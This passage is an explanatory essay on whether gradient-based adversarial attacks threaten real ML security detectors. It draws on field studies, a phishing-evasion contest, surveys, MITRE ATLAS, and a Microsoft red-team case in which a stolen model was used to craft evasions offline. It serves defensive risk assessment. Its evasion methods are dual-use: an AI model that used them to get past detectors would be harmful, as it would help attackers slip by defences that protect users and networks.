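The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that gradient attacks are absent, because its method would probably have missed them. The researchers inspected screenshots by eye, and a small ε is meant to keep changes invisible. They also looked only at pages that the detector classified with low confidence. Iterated attacks often produce confident errors, and the researchers would never have seen a page that the detector classified as harmless with high confidence.

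Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be certain how an attacker made a given page without asking the attacker. In the slides for a 2023 conference talk, they asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

### Obstacles outside the model

A real attacker faces a whole system, and the classifier is only one part of it. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defence, which has four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour, such as acting too fast. Only the last examines the content of a post. Most research attacks target a classifier like the one in the last layer. The first layer will probably stop someone who sends thousands of test posts to estimate that classifier's gradient, and a blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer caught them.

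Intrusion detectors can be harder still to study from outside. Traffic that matches a known attack signature may be handled separately and never reach a learned model, in which case an adversarial example that would fool the model has no effect. The model's output goes to the network's administrators, who may act on it hours later or not at all, so an intruder sees at most an indirect and delayed effect. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), an earlier paper by elShehaby and Matrawy, adds that modern models change over time, so a record crafted against a detector may fail a month later.

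Complexity alone doesn't make a system robust, and skilled people can get past learned detectors without gradients. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors accepted them, without changing how the pages looked in a browser. The detectors returned a probability for each page submitted. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

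The winners had planned to build a copy of the detectors and attack that, as a researcher might. This would have taken too many queries, so they relied on their knowledge of web pages instead. The third-place team was one person who finished in 12 days, while the two winners made their last submission on day 42. They spent part of that time waiting to see how others did, so the dates exaggerate the difference in effort. But researchers usually measure an attack's effort by the number of queries. The winning attack used the fewest, and that count leaves out the work of two specialists.

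### Practitioners and incident records

Several surveys have found that companies give these attacks a low priority. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise five from 2020 to 2022. In the first, most participants from 28 companies didn't know how to answer questions about adversarial machine learning, and those who had a concern worried mainly about poisoned training data. In the last, hundreds of practitioners generally responded "Why do so?" when Grosse and colleagues asked them about countermeasures.

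The risk can be real even where concern is low. Another of the five studies found that 41% of phone apps with machine learning didn't protect their models at all. Anyone could extract such a model and gain the white-box access that BIM needs.

Grosse also led a later survey, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). elShehaby and Matrawy cite its finding that research datasets tend to have far more features than real deployments. The number of features in traffic datasets is also growing. UNSW-NB15, from 2015, has 40 to 50 features before encoding, and a 2025 revision of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 has more than 300. In elShehaby and Matrawy's own experiments, gradient attacks generally did better with more features, so tests on records with very many features may overstate how vulnerable a deployed detector is.

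Security teams also use MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The July 2026 version rates each technique's maturity. It lists white-box optimisation, the category that includes BIM, as "Demonstrated", along with black-box optimisation and transfer from a substitute model. Manual modification, in which someone changes an input by trial and error, is at the more mature level "Realized".

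MITRE also assigns the level "Realized" to obtaining attack software, and names CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Foolbox as examples that criminals could misuse. That level doesn't show that criminals have used those libraries, because the same entry also covers tools not designed to attack AI.

The strongest case for gradient attacks in the catalogue is an exercise at Microsoft. According to PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, a copy of the MITRE record, a red team (security staff who play the attacker) obtained the target model and its data. The team optimised adversarial examples offline with full access to the model, checked them through an exposed interface and then evaded the production system. A white-box attack can therefore work on a real service once an intruder has stolen the model. But the attackers here were working for the company, and stealing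 a model is a serious breach in itself.

PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System* is classified as an incident and reports that the logs of a commercial phishing detector contained adversarial examples. The description closely matches the detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied. If it is the same case, the adversarial examples are pages with blurred logos and missing names. Anyone who counts incidents by keyword could mistake such a record for proof that attackers use gradients.

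*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews many supposedly real cases, most of them from ATLAS, and finds recurring problems. In some, the attack wouldn't have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics attacked a production system without malice, and it is unclear who else would bother. The paper argues that redesigning the surrounding system could often reduce the risk without making the model more robust.

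The newest additions to ATLAS concern other threats. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 45 new techniques and 20 new case studies, and identify language models and AI agents as a major area of growth. The project's first practice scenarios for defenders involved prompt injection, in which hidden or hostile instructions mislead a chatbot.

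### The dispute over practical relevance

The best argument for gradient attacks is that they serve as a stress test. Defenders can't count on keeping a model secret, and Microsoft's red team showed what happens when that secrecy fails. Ibitoye and colleagues argue that models in network security face more active opposition than most because adversaries constantly look for ways past them. On this view, it would be a mistake to wait for a confirmed incident, especially when defenders have no reliable way to recognise one.

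A gradient attack can also show what a patient attacker could find without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges that real attackers may not compute gradients, but assumes they would run much the same search as its own attack, choosing candidate changes at random and keeping the best. Under that assumption, gradients save testers time in finding weaknesses that attackers could find more slowly. elShehaby and Matrawy call gradient attacks impractical against real intrusion detectors but still test with them, reasoning that a design that survives an unrealistically strong attacker should do even better under realistic conditions.

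Critics reply that security budgets are limited and attackers choose the easiest method that works. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that most of the effort in an attack goes into building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious feature in common, rather than into optimising an adversarial example. Many ordinary attacks already got past detectors, and Berlin saw no reason to prioritise adversarial examples over them.

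Apruzzese and colleagues turn this into a rule: a defence is worth having if it costs much less than the losses it prevents. Suppose a successful evasion would cost a company $100,000, and gradient attacks are likely to cause one every 50 years. The expected loss is $2,000 a year. Adversarial training that cost more than this would waste money even if it worked perfectly. The same money might stop several attacks a week that use blurred logos.

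Research has also concentrated on a narrow set of problems. Apruzzese and colleagues examined all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against those attacks, at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. They found that 89% considered only deep learning and 63% used image data, while just 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. They accept that researchers can legitimately assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, but they object to treating the result as a measure of everyday risk.

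Much of the remaining disagreement between the two positions is about how likely a gradient attack is. Incident evidence can't settle this because it reveals crude attacks more reliably than subtle ones. But the stress-test argument has a weakness regardless of that evidence, because a worst-case test covers easier attacks only if they fall within its limits, and simple tricks often fall outside them. For example, blurring a logo can change many pixels by far more than a small ε. A traffic detector might withstand BIM at ε = 0.1 and still fail when the sender pauses for two seconds between packets.

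For flow records, the limits on changes would have to come from what a sender can do. A tester could start with simple changes, such as delays and padding, recompute the features from the altered packets, and count the attacks that still work and raise no alarm. The tester could then run an iterated search under the same limits to look for anything the simple changes missed. If the search found little more, the operator would have a reason to spend the money elsewhere.
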